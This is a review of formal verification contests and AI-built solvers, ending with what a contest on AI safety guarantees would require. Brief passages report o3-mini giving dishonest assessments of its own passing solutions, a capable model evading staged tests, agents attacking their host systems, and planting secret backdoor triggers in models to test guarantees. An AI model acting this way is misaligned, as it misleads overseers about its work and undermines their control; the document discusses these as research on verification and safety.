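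The organisers did not set this up as a contest. One group might prove that the server's protocol is correct, and another that an implementation follows it. Four groups presented their approaches at an online workshop in April 2020, according to VerifyThis. Weigl's *MCRL2 PGP protocol model* lists some early output: a formal model of the protocol by Wytse Oortwijn, a Scala version of the server by Gidon Ernst, and Weigl's own version in Java. De Gouw, Ulbrich and Weigl (2020) then applied KeY, a verifier for Java, in *The KeY Approach on Hagrid*.

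As with translations into SV-LIB, a proof about a Java version carries over to the Rust server only if the two behave alike. The groups also wrote their specifications in different languages, which makes it hard to combine their proofs. The participants scheduled online discussions of specification languages in November 2020 and June 2021. A later challenge used memcached, which many websites use to keep frequently needed data in memory. According to *The VerifyThis Collaborative Long-Term Challenge Series* (2025), the organisers still emphasise getting groups to share specifications and proofs.

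These projects are closer to engineering practice than the contest is, but nobody can compare their results because the groups choose different parts of the system and different properties, and put in different amounts of effort.

### AI on VerifyThis problems

*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) turns 41 of the contest's problems from 2011 to 2024 into 154 tasks for language models. For each task, a model had to write the specification, the program and the proof for one of seven verification tools. It then had four more attempts, each with the tool's error messages from the previous ones. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of nine models, passed 3.62% of the tasks on the first attempt and 9.37% after the feedback.

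Even these low figures were too high, because a solution passed if the tool reported no errors, so a correct proof of a trivial specification counted. The researchers asked each model whether its own passing solutions matched the problem, and on average the models classified only 43% of them as matching. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 7.98% of the tasks but classified only 45% of those solutions as faithful, which leaves about 3.6%. The researchers inspected some of the solutions by hand and found that most models' assessments were honest, except o3-mini's.

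The models did best with CBMC, which checks C programs up to a fixed number of steps. They passed 18% of the tasks with it on average, compared with 0.4% with VeriFast. Deng and colleagues attribute this to CBMC's closeness to ordinary C. But seven of the nine models rated no more than about a quarter of their own passing CBMC solutions as faithful to the problem, so weak specifications probably explain part of the advantage.

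Those models are now several generations old. Newer evidence comes from *VeriContest* (2026), a similar benchmark of programming puzzles in Rust. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote code that passed the tests for 92.18% of the puzzles. When it was given the specification and the code and had to supply only the proof, it succeeded on 13.95%. By October *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) had reported the benchmark solved, using a verifier that relies on the proof assistant Lean.

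VeriContest also tests specifications automatically. Its 946 main problems come with wrong results that a correct specification must reject. The last row of the table of left neighbours could serve as such a test. Index and Value both accept it, so they are incomplete, while Smallest rejects it at position 8. These tests replace part of the judges' work if somebody already knows the right answers and thinks of the right mistakes. A specification can pass every test and still miss a case, and several teams' specifications missed one in the relaxed prefix problem.

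The 2026 contest allowed AI tools as long as teams declared which ones they used. VerifyThis' *Latest Awards* lists a prize for the "Most Impressive Use of AI", which went to NaginAI, Nicolas Klose's one-person team. The prize for best overall team went to Li-yao Xia and Jacques-Henri Jourdan. Since every team could use AI, the overall result doesn't show that people working without it still do better.

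Under the rule, teams are still limited to two people, but those two can now direct any number of AI agents. If more teams finish their proofs as a result, the judges will have more specifications to read in the same single day.

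## What the contests have done for the tools

SV-COMP, SMT-COMP and VNN-COMP reuse many of their tasks, and old versions of the tools are archived, so researchers can run an old tool and a new one on the same tasks and the same computer and count how many each solves. This measures progress but doesn't show whether the contests caused it. VerifyThis sets new problems every year, so its results can't show whether verification tools have improved.

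### Old and new tools on the same tasks

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran twenty-year-old SAT solvers on new computers and modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers. They found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware to progress in SAT solving.

The same solver can solve a different number of tasks on a different machine. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, reran the top two solvers of SAT Competition 2025 on their own machines, with the contest's tasks and time limit. The winner solved 334 tasks instead of the official 327, and the runner-up solved 331 instead of 321. These gains of 7 and 10 tasks exceed the official gap of 6 between first and second place. Comparing solved counts from different years is therefore of little use unless somebody reruns the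 solvers on one machine.

Every year, SV-COMP also runs tools whose developers have stopped taking part, so its results compare them with current entrants. Two of these older entries, VeriAbs and VeriAbsL, outscored the 2026 winner of the reachability category, although they were allowed to use an older witness format. This allowance made no difference on programs with arrays, where no tool needed a correctness witness. On those programs, VeriAbs scored 478 of 741 possible points, while Symbiotic, the best tool still in the contest, scored 215. Either the current teams have yet to catch up on arrays, or the methods in VeriAbs suit these particular tasks unusually well.

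In some areas, the tasks are too easy to show any progress except in speed. SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) covers formulas about equality that contain no quantifiers (phrases such as "for every x"). The solver Yices2 solved all 3,821 of them, in less than half a second of processor time on average. Quantifiers make the problem much harder. In *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), which includes them, the winner, cvc5, solved 1,714 of 4,426 tasks and ran out of time on the rest.

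A history of individual formulas would be more informative than one year's totals. *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library* describes a database that combines information about each formula with the results of every past SMT-COMP. Researchers could use it to find when a formula first became solvable, but they would have to rerun the old solvers to rule out the effect of newer machines.

### SV-COMP's entrants and winners

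The number of verifiers in SV-COMP rose from 10 in 2012 to 74 in 2026. Beyer and Strejček break the figures down by year:

| Year | Verifiers entered by their developers | Verifiers outside the rankings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2013 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 2014 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 2015 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 2016 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 2017 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 2018 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 2019 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
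| 2020 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 2021 | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| 2022 | 36 | 11 | 47 |
| 2023 | 34 | 18 | 52 |
| 2024 | 32 | 26 | 58 |
| 2025 | 35 | 27 | 62 |
| 2026 | 45 | 29 | 74 |

The third column consists mainly of old tools that the organisers keep running. It also includes some meta verifiers (combinations of existing tools) up to 2024, and its 2022 figure omits three new tools that should be counted. Developers entered 35 verifiers in both 2016 and 2025, so most of the growth between those years came from the old tools. In 2026 the number of active entries rose to 45, clearly above the 2016 level for the first time.

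These were the medallists in 2026:

| Category | Tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden function never reached | 14,375 | CPAchecker | ESBMC-kind | Symbiotic |
| Memory safety and cleanup | 4,145 | Symbiotic | CPAchecker | UAutomizer |
| Concurrency | 3,124 | Deagle | Dartagnan | iekke |
| No signed overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | UAutomizer | UTaipan |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | UAutomizer | AProVE |
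| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | Symbiotic | CPAchecker |
| All C tasks | 36,402 | UAutomizer | CPAchecker | Symbiotic |
| All C tasks, "true" answers only | 36,402 | UAutomizer | Goblint | Mopsa |
| All C tasks, "false" answers only | 36,402 | Symbiotic | CPAchecker | UAutomizer |
| All Java tasks | 1,731 | JBMC | GDart | JLiSA |

UParalizer earned 83% of the available points for overflows and Deagle 82% for concurrency. Mopsa's 38% was enough to win the software systems category, which contains code from device drivers and other real software. The verifiers thus have the most room to improve on the tasks that most resemble industrial work.

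The same few tools tend to win for years. ULTIMATE's *Awards*, a page by the group behind UAutomizer, lists overall victories for the tool in 2016, 2017 and every year from 2023 to 2026. In CASC, the contest for theorem provers, Vampire won every division in July 2026 for the second year running, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). Vampire comes from TU Wien.

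### The SAT and SMT results of 2026

SAT Competition 2026 ran solvers on one processor core, on 32 and on 800. SAtRes, the Karlsruhe group behind the solver Mallob, reports these winning results:

| Track | Time limit per task | Winner | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main, 1 core | 5,000 s | Kissat with Satsuma | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | 1,000 s | Mallob with Satsuma | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | 200 s | Mallob with Satsuma | 301 |

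Mallob, the winner on 800 cores, had 32 times as much processor time per task as the winner on one core and solved 9% more tasks. The extra cores were more useful for saving time, since Mallob needed at most 200 seconds for each answer. It was the only qualified solver in the cloud track, so this result can't show how it compares with other solvers on that many cores.

In SMT-COMP 2026, OpenSMT and Yices took the first two places for linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Bitwuzllob, which combines Mallob with the SMT solver Bitwuzla, won the parallel track's division for fixed-size machine numbers by a wide margin. The year before, SMT-COMP (2025) had ranked STP-Parti-Bitwuzla first in that division, and its name suggests that it also builds on Bitwuzla. Similarly, in SAT solving, the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026) reports an award to Armin Biere, a professor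 there, for open-source solvers on which many SAT Competition winners are based.

### VNN-COMP since 2020

VNN-COMP began in 2020 as an informal comparison, and its organisers have required common file formats since 2021. Twelve teams took part in 2021, seven in 2023 and eleven in 2026. α,β-CROWN has won every edition since 2021. VGG16, still the largest network, was added to the task sets in 2022, and the small vision transformers were added in 2023.

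Ladner and colleagues give these results for the 24 regular sets of 2026, which contain 3,373 tasks. The best tool in each set gets 100 points, so the maximum is 2,400.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Violations found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
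| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The wrong answers include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. This explains Agate's 955 wrong answers, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also won the extended track with the full 600 points, ahead of vibecheck (574) and PyRAT (478).

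SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a problem into cases, solved 1,551 tasks, or 46% of the regular track, using methods that are several years old.

Scores from different years are hard to compare. NeuralSAT earned 89% of the possible points in 2025 and 72% in 2026 with the same code. Between those contests, the organisers raised the number of regular sets from 16 to 24 and changed how they checked counterexamples. Rival tools also improved, which affected NeuralSAT's score because each tool's points depend on the best result in the set. The organisers have also changed the penalties and the speed bonus over the years. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding scored sets designed to track progress from year to year.

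A set that Konstantin Kaulen proposed in 2026 gives a better idea of what remains to be done. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test pictures per network. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. Two of the networks differ mainly in width:

| Network | Pictures proved robust | Timeouts | Highest possible share |
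|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column adds the first two, which treats every undecided property as if it held. The standard network looks more robust, but the wide one could be better, and it would take a stronger verifier to decide.

### What a weaker solver can add

A ranking by solved tasks undervalues a solver that succeeds where the others fail. To measure this, researchers use the virtual best solver, an imaginary tool that always picks the entrant that solves the task fastest. It solves every task that at least one entrant can solve. For its "largest contribution" award, SMT-COMP removes one solver at a time from the field and measures how much worse the virtual best solver becomes. For solved tasks, the contribution of a solver is

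> 1 − (tasks solved without it) ÷ (tasks solved with it)

Suppose a division has ten tasks and three solvers. A solves tasks 1 to 8, B solves tasks 1 to 7, and C solves tasks 1, 2, 9 and 10. Together they solve all ten.

| Solver | Tasks solved | Tasks the other two solve | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0.2 |

C ranks last by solved tasks but first by contribution, while B can add only speed. However, the measure works badly for similar tools. If someone entered a near copy of C, the copy would also solve tasks 9 and 10, and both would have a contribution of zero.

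The Model Checking Contest introduced a simpler version of this idea in 2026. According to MCC (2026), the new James Cook award goes to the tool with the most correct answers that no other tool found, and the Blue Whale award goes to the tool with the most correct answers overall.

Unlike the virtual best solver, which always picks the right tool, a real combination of tools has to guess which one will work. Nacpa, a meta verifier in SV-COMP, did slightly better than CPAchecker on several groups of reachability tasks. But on a group of 6,789 correct programs it scored −40,158, which means it raised at least 2,510 false alarms, since each one loses 16 points.

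### Are neural network verifiers converging?

Ladner and colleagues observe that the best tools in VNN-COMP now share one approach, linear bound propagation on graphics processors within a branch-and-bound search. Bound propagation replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines that enclose it, and then carries linear formulas through the network instead of separate ranges. Take the tiny network from the first section with ε = 0.2, where separate ranges failed to prove that the label stays A. There z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.7, and h₂ = max(0, z) never rises above the line 0.875 × (z + 0.1). Since h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ throughout the region,

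> h₁ − h₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.875 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = 0.125x₁ + 1.875x₂ − 0.0875

With x₁ at least 0.4 and x₂ at least 0.1, this is at least 0.15, so the property holds without a case split. At ε = 0.28 the same calculation gives about −0.09, which is too low to prove the property. Branch and bound then splits the problem, here into z ≥ 0 and z < 0, and computes a new bound for each half. These bounds are 0.04 and 0.34, both positive, so the property holds. In a large network the tool repeats this many times, discarding each part it has proved. Since the calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, a graphics processor can handle many parts at once.

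In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on 79 networks as a practitioner would, without the adaptation that developers do for VNN-COMP. No verifier was best in every case, and their strengths were complementary, so running several together would have been more efficient.

The 2026 results leave less room for gains from combining tools. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks, so all the other tools together could add at most 209. That puts it close to the virtual best solver on these tasks, but its developers proposed several of the sets and tuned it to them, and a practitioner with an unfamiliar network might still gain from a second verifier. A tool that gives false proofs can also seem to complement the others, because it appears to solve tasks they cannot. False proofs were part of the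 reason NNV had the highest score on a set of image classifiers in 2025.

### Solvers written by AI

In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an AI agent build an SMT solver for quantifier-free formulas about equality without any human-written code. The solver was competitive on tasks from SMT-LIB. It can write proofs in the proof assistant Lean for unsatisfiable formulas, but the agent did not produce complete proofs in all cases.

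A later solver, primo, reached the top. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* describes how agents from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote about 35,000 lines of code for linear real arithmetic and another 14,000 lines of tests. The agents could read research papers and see how other solvers performed, but could not read those solvers' source code. Janota and Jakubův, who supervised the work, found that an agent sometimes ignored parts of the literature and needed guidance on what to improve.

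Janota and Jakubův then tuned 11 of primo's options, which allow 8,640 combinations, on 473 tasks for up to 12 hours per run. The best combination changed only two options from their defaults. On the SMT-COMP 2026 tasks with the contest's time limit, it lowered the PAR-2 score (which penalises unsolved tasks heavily) by 28% compared with untuned primo and by 13% compared with OpenSMT. Untuned primo's score was therefore about 21% worse than OpenSMT's. The comparison favoured primo because OpenSMT ran with its default settings, but the tuned solver's advantage also appeared on tasks that they had not used for tuning.

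Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, took two months to build, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. Its developers at Stony Brook University also work on nnenum, a verifier several years older, which came eleventh. Vibecheck solved 3,108 tasks with no wrong answers, while nnenum solved 1,378 and gave 58 wrong answers. Part of the difference is due to hardware, since nnenum ran without a graphics processor.

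Yu and colleagues built SATLUTION, a system that improves existing SAT solvers, and started it with five from the 2024 competition. In each of about 70 rounds, one AI model planned changes and another edited the code. The system then ran the new version on the 2024 tasks and checked its answers and proofs. It discarded four versions that failed these checks. Another 11 crashed on some tasks, and nine were much slower.

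The evolved solvers were developed without the tasks of the 2025 competition. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344 of those tasks, while the human-designed winner solved 334 on the same machines. If Yu and colleagues chose these three after seeing the 2025 results, the margin is somewhat inflated, but the gains clearly carried over to new tasks.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a more cautious method, AutoModSAT. The researchers first divided a solver into separate modules, because language models struggle with the entangled code of established solvers. This made the solver less efficient than Kissat and CaDiCaL, two leading solvers. A language model then searched for better heuristics within the modules, and the resulting solver outperformed the existing ones on several sets of tasks.

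### Would the tools have improved anyway?

Nobody has compared a field that has a contest with an otherwise similar field without one. Developers publish papers, have industrial users and benefit from faster computers, so solvers would probably have improved without rankings. SMT-LIB, the library behind SMT-COMP, could also exist without a contest.

The contests' effect on tools is easiest to trace in bug fixes. Agate's developer fixed the counterexample bug after the 2026 contest and extended the tool's tests to catch similar ones. In 2025, SobolBox made most of its recorded errors on a set of tasks with true/false inputs. For such tasks, the 2026 version uses a separate search that never answers "unsat", and it had two recorded errors in total. SV-COMP's training phase leads to similar fixes before each final run.

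SATLUTION, one of the AI projects, needed open solvers to start from, tasks to measure each change and proof checkers to reject wrong answers. It took the solvers and tasks from SAT Competition 2024. This is better evidence for the value of shared tasks and code than for the value of medals, but the contest is a major reason why developers publish tasks and code in a form others can use.

Another objection is that scores reward engineering more than new ideas. Primo is some evidence for this, since its agents mostly combined published techniques and changing two settings moved it from behind OpenSMT to ahead of it. A small lead in a ranking may therefore reflect tuning. But new ideas can win too. Satsuma's way of handling symmetry was part of the winning entries in all three tracks of SAT Competition 2026. In 2025, α,β-CROWN added a method that discards parts of the search early, and its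 developers report that this cut the running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of controllers.

Tools may also suit the contest's tasks better than their users' problems. The best evidence against this comes from new tasks, and SATLUTION and primo both provide some, though their new tasks are of a familiar kind. VeriAbs may be an example of a tool that scores well because its methods happen to suit a particular collection of tasks.

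Amazon Web Services checks its customers' access rules with SMT solvers, and its use of them grew from a thousand queries a day to a billion in five years (Rungta, 2022, *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*). Some companies also develop verifiers that compete in the contests. In SV-COMP 2026, PROTON from Tata Consultancy Services won the termination category, Dartagnan from Huawei came second in concurrency, and JBMC from Diffblue won the Java category. These examples show that the technology is useful, but Amazon might have adopted SMT solvers without SMT-COMP.

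Teams entering SV-COMP register their tools in a standard format so that the organisers can run them automatically. SoSy-Lab, the Munich laboratory that hosts the contest, describes in *FM Meets AI* how AI coding agents can now use these records outside the contest to find more than 60 verifiers and 20 test generators, run them without manual setup, and interpret their results.

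## What a scored contest for AI safety guarantees would need

SV-COMP can deduct 32 points for a wrong proof because every entrant understands a claim such as "this program never calls that function" the same way. Few claims about AI safety are that definite. The table lists five kinds of safety claim, starting with the easiest to score.

| Claim | What exists so far | What stands in the way of scoring it |
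|---|---|---|
| A small network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a region | VNN-COMP | Nothing, though "unsat" answers still come without proofs |
| A network keeps a physical system within safe limits | An unranked category of ARCH-COMP | No common file format and no certificates |
| A program written by AI meets a formal specification | Benchmarks such as VeriContest, and funded teams that write machine-checked proofs | Little, if the organisers supply the specification |
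| A larger model fails at most a stated share of the time | Proofs about one-layer models, and a contest in estimating average outputs | The proofs do not scale, and the estimates are not proofs |
| A model will not deceive its users | Test questions that stand in for the property | Nobody has an agreed specification |

### Networks that control a physical system

Whether a controller is safe depends on what it controls, so a task has to include equations for the physical system as well as the network. ARCH-COMP has a category for such tasks, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth edition. Four tools were run on 12 systems, which the result tables split into 23 tasks.

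One of the systems is a car that follows another. Every tenth of a second, a network receives the cars' speeds and the gap between them and sets the rear car's acceleration. The gap starts between 79 and 100 metres, and then the front car brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds.

A tool begins with the set of all possible starting states. It computes a range that contains every acceleration the network could choose for them, then uses the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the cars could be in a tenth of a second later. It repeats this 50 times to cover the five seconds. If the gap is large enough in all of these sets, the property holds. But each set is slightly too large, and the next round starts from it, so the excess can grow until the tool can no longer prove the property.

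| Tool | Proved | Violation found | Unknown | No result listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

Together, the tools proved 14 tasks as stated and found violations in seven. CORA proved a pole-balancing task only for a smaller set of starting states, and a spacecraft docking task remained unresolved for another year. The 12 systems were the same as in 2025, and the verdicts were essentially the same. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons.

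Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools, and adding up points from their results would give misleading scores. Three tools proved that a controller keeps a pendulum within its limits, while immrax found a violation. But immrax had solved a different problem, in which the network adjusts the force continuously instead of at fixed intervals. A script that applied VNN-COMP's counterexample rule would have penalised the three correct tools. On another task, about the attitude of a rotating body, immrax's table lists a violation but the text reports a proof.

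Partial proofs cause a similar problem. For the pole-balancing task, CORA shrank each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the volume in four dimensions, and CORA's table marks the result as proved. For a quadrotor, JuliaReach shrank six ranges to a hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume, and JuliaReach's table lists the result as unknown. A scored contest could divide the starting states into fixed boxes and award points for each box. It would also need a standard file format, because the specifications are currently plain text.

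### Code and actions produced by AI

Scoring AI-written code is straightforward if the organisers write the specification and a proof assistant checks the proof. It is much harder if the AI also translates the requirement into a formal specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that such translations are usually correct in syntax but often wrong in meaning. When the meaning is wrong, even a valid proof gives false assurance, because it proves the wrong condition.

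A language model also cannot simply replace the proof checker. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) tests language models as verifiers of memory safety and recommends them only as decision support, because a model may call an unsafe program safe.

Another option is to prove properties of the software that surrounds an AI agent. Such a proof can establish that the agent never sends a message to an address outside an approved list, whatever text the model generates, but not that its messages are honest. *Containment Verification* (2026) excludes truthfulness and non-deception because its proofs cover only typed actions, their arguments and the state of the system. The proofs also apply to a formal model of the surrounding software, so someone still has to show that the running Python code matches it.

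A contest on agents would have to score usefulness as well as safety, because an agent can avoid every unsafe action by doing nothing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete tasks safely.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that AI agents may attack the systems they run on, and that each verified component leaves them fewer vulnerabilities to exploit. Organisers therefore have a reason to start with code, though verifying a firewall proves nothing about the intentions of the agent behind it.

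### Bounds on what a larger model does

VNN-COMP's specifications usually concern a small region around one input. A user of a language model would rather know how often it fails across all the inputs it is likely to receive. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick out the largest number in a list.

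If each list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and running the model on all of them would prove its exact accuracy. For a larger task, such a proof would be far too long. Gross and colleagues therefore studied how the model finds the largest number, and used that explanation to cover many lists with a single worst-case calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the procedure as a program that takes the model's parameters and an explanation and returns a guaranteed bound. A more faithful explanation gives a shorter proof and a tighter bound, so the bound also measures the quality of the explanation. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) did further work with the method.

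The main obstacle is the part of the model's behaviour that the explanation leaves out. It consists of many small errors with no pattern, and a proof has to assume that they all push in the wrong direction. A hundred errors of 0.01 each add up to 1 in the worst case, but typically to about 0.1 if their signs are random. Larger models have more of these errors, so the guaranteed bound soon becomes useless.

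Good explanations are also scarce. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, writes that the largest model his group more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that substantial effort has not been enough to understand one with 432. The group is part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tries to predict a model's behaviour from its parameters. ARC has given up worst-case proofs in favour of estimates, which assume that unexplained errors behave like random ones. Its long-term plan is to follow how structure forms during training, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate (Winer, 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*).

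In June 2026 ARC turned a first step of this plan into a contest with prizes. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains why running a system many times may not be enough, since a highly intelligent system may not fall for a staged temptation. Entrants receive the parameters of a random network built from ReLUs and have to estimate its average output over random inputs, within a limit on computation. According to AIcrowd's *Problem setup*, a page by the platform that hosts the contest, the score is

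> mean squared error × max(0.1, computation used ÷ computation allowed)

Lower scores are better. An entry improves its score by using less computation, down to a tenth of its allowance. If an entry exceeds its allowance, the organisers replace its predictions with zeros.

The obvious method is to average the network's outputs over random inputs. With n inputs, the expected squared error is proportional to 1/n. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase's networks have 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and 16.8 million parameters. If each parameter takes two operations, the compute allowance covers about 65,000 runs. That is plenty for estimating an average, but a failure that occurs once in a million inputs would have only a 6% chance of appearing in any of them.

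ARC expects the best methods to avoid sampling altogether. In the first phase, which used 32-layer networks, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to help alternatives to sampling. The two phases offered $150,000 in prizes, and the second closed to entries on 17 October.

Theory also limits what to expect. ARC had conjectured that for any computation on random inputs, some method of this kind would have squared errors that add up to a finite total over ever larger budgets. For sampling, the total is infinite because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases in which the conjecture holds, including the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula of clauses, and a counterexample to the general conjecture,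 which an internal OpenAI model found. The counterexample does not refute ARC's weaker principle that a method based on the network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling.

### Claims without a specification

A contest on a claim such as "this model will not deceive its users" would need a definition of deception that a program could test. The definition would have to cover what the model takes to be true, what its words would lead a reader to believe, and perhaps whether it aims to mislead. No contest has such a definition, and researchers measure deception with public sets of test questions.

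In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception. The best methods also worked on a set of questions the agents had not used for training, in longer conversations and on larger models. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. This is good evidence that the methods reduce deception, but tests cover only the situations that somebody tried. Organisers could rank training methods with such tests without claiming that the winner guarantees anything.

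*Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract for a June 2026 PLDI keynote, promises more, including certificates that cover the risk of catastrophic conversations. A contest that scored such certificates would have to define exactly what counts as catastrophic and which distribution of conversations the risk is calculated over. An entrant who could choose either one could easily make the guarantee look better.

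### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and others, proposes a general scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The car-following example has all three on a small scale. The equations of motion are the world model, the minimum gap is the specification, and CORA is the verifier, though it doesn't produce a checkable proof.

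The main argument for the scheme is that a proof is usually much easier to check than to find, so an untrusted AI can search for one while people need to trust only a small checker. A proof also covers situations nobody thought to test, as long as the world model includes them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI systems can learn suitable world models and cites methods that measure the error of a learned model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its priorities but notes that sound models of the physical world remain hard to build.

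The framework's main public funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since narrowed its aims. It backed Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. The programme aimed to show that AI could manage critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the programme's machine-learning track because general AI models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills without it.

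Nora Ammann now leads the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In her new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million for the cancelled track to tools for modelling and proof. She also judges that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the first application. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists an Oxford project on certifying AI agents. Outside ARIA, the newsletter "Progress in GSAI" is now called *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its writer still likes the framework's paper but calls it "very scifi", and sees more value in easier work that nobody would otherwise do.

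Critics think the framework misdirects effort. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares it with the models that structural engineers use to estimate loads on a bridge, and objects that its supporters hope for far stronger guarantees than such models provide. A proof about a model of the world holds in the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, whose author works on formal methods, similarly argues that a proof connects a program to its specification but does not establish how the specification relates to the world.

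One of the framework's defenders replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that AI would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, making many safety applications possible. AI provers have improved about as fast as the defender expected, and an AI model found the counterexample to ARC's conjecture. But the critics' main point was not that proofs are too hard to find. As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification and the world model make up a larger share of what can still go wrong. Ammann accepts this, writing that trust becomes concentrated in "the specs and surrounding assumptions".

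The remaining disagreement is about how large a world model people can check. For a firewall, the model has to describe packets, rules and perhaps the hardware, and engineers can inspect it line by line. For an AI agent that negotiates with people, the model would also have to describe how those people react. The critics have the better case on such agents, and nobody has yet solved the problem. Organisers also cannot score a world model only by its predictions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a model is safe to plan with, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can still lead to unsafe decisions.

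### Tasks and expected results

VNN-COMP's method of collecting tasks through open proposals and votes would suit a contest on AI safety guarantees. But the best AI models have secret parameters, so outsiders can't use them as tasks. Organisers would have to use published models, such as those in the AlgZoo collection, which have 8 to 1,408 parameters, or larger models with open weights. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that let others check a proof without seeing sensitive information, though these need much more work. Anyone who accepts such a proof also needs evidence that it is about the version of the model in use.

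The known-answer method of SoundnessBench would work well for catching false claims. Organisers can train a model to misbehave on a secret trigger, so any guarantee that covers the trigger must be wrong. True claims are harder to confirm. A model with no planted fault may still have others, and organisers learn little if every entrant says "safe". They can estimate a model's average output by running it on far more inputs than any entrant can, but measuring the rate of a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs this way would take several billion runs.

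### When a false guarantee costs a thousand times more

In SV-COMP, a wrong proof costs 16 times as much as a right one earns. Suppose that a false guarantee about an AI system costs 1,000 times as much as a true one is worth. The break-even error rate, below which giving an answer pays, is then

> 1/(1 + 1,000) = 1/1,001, or about 0.1%

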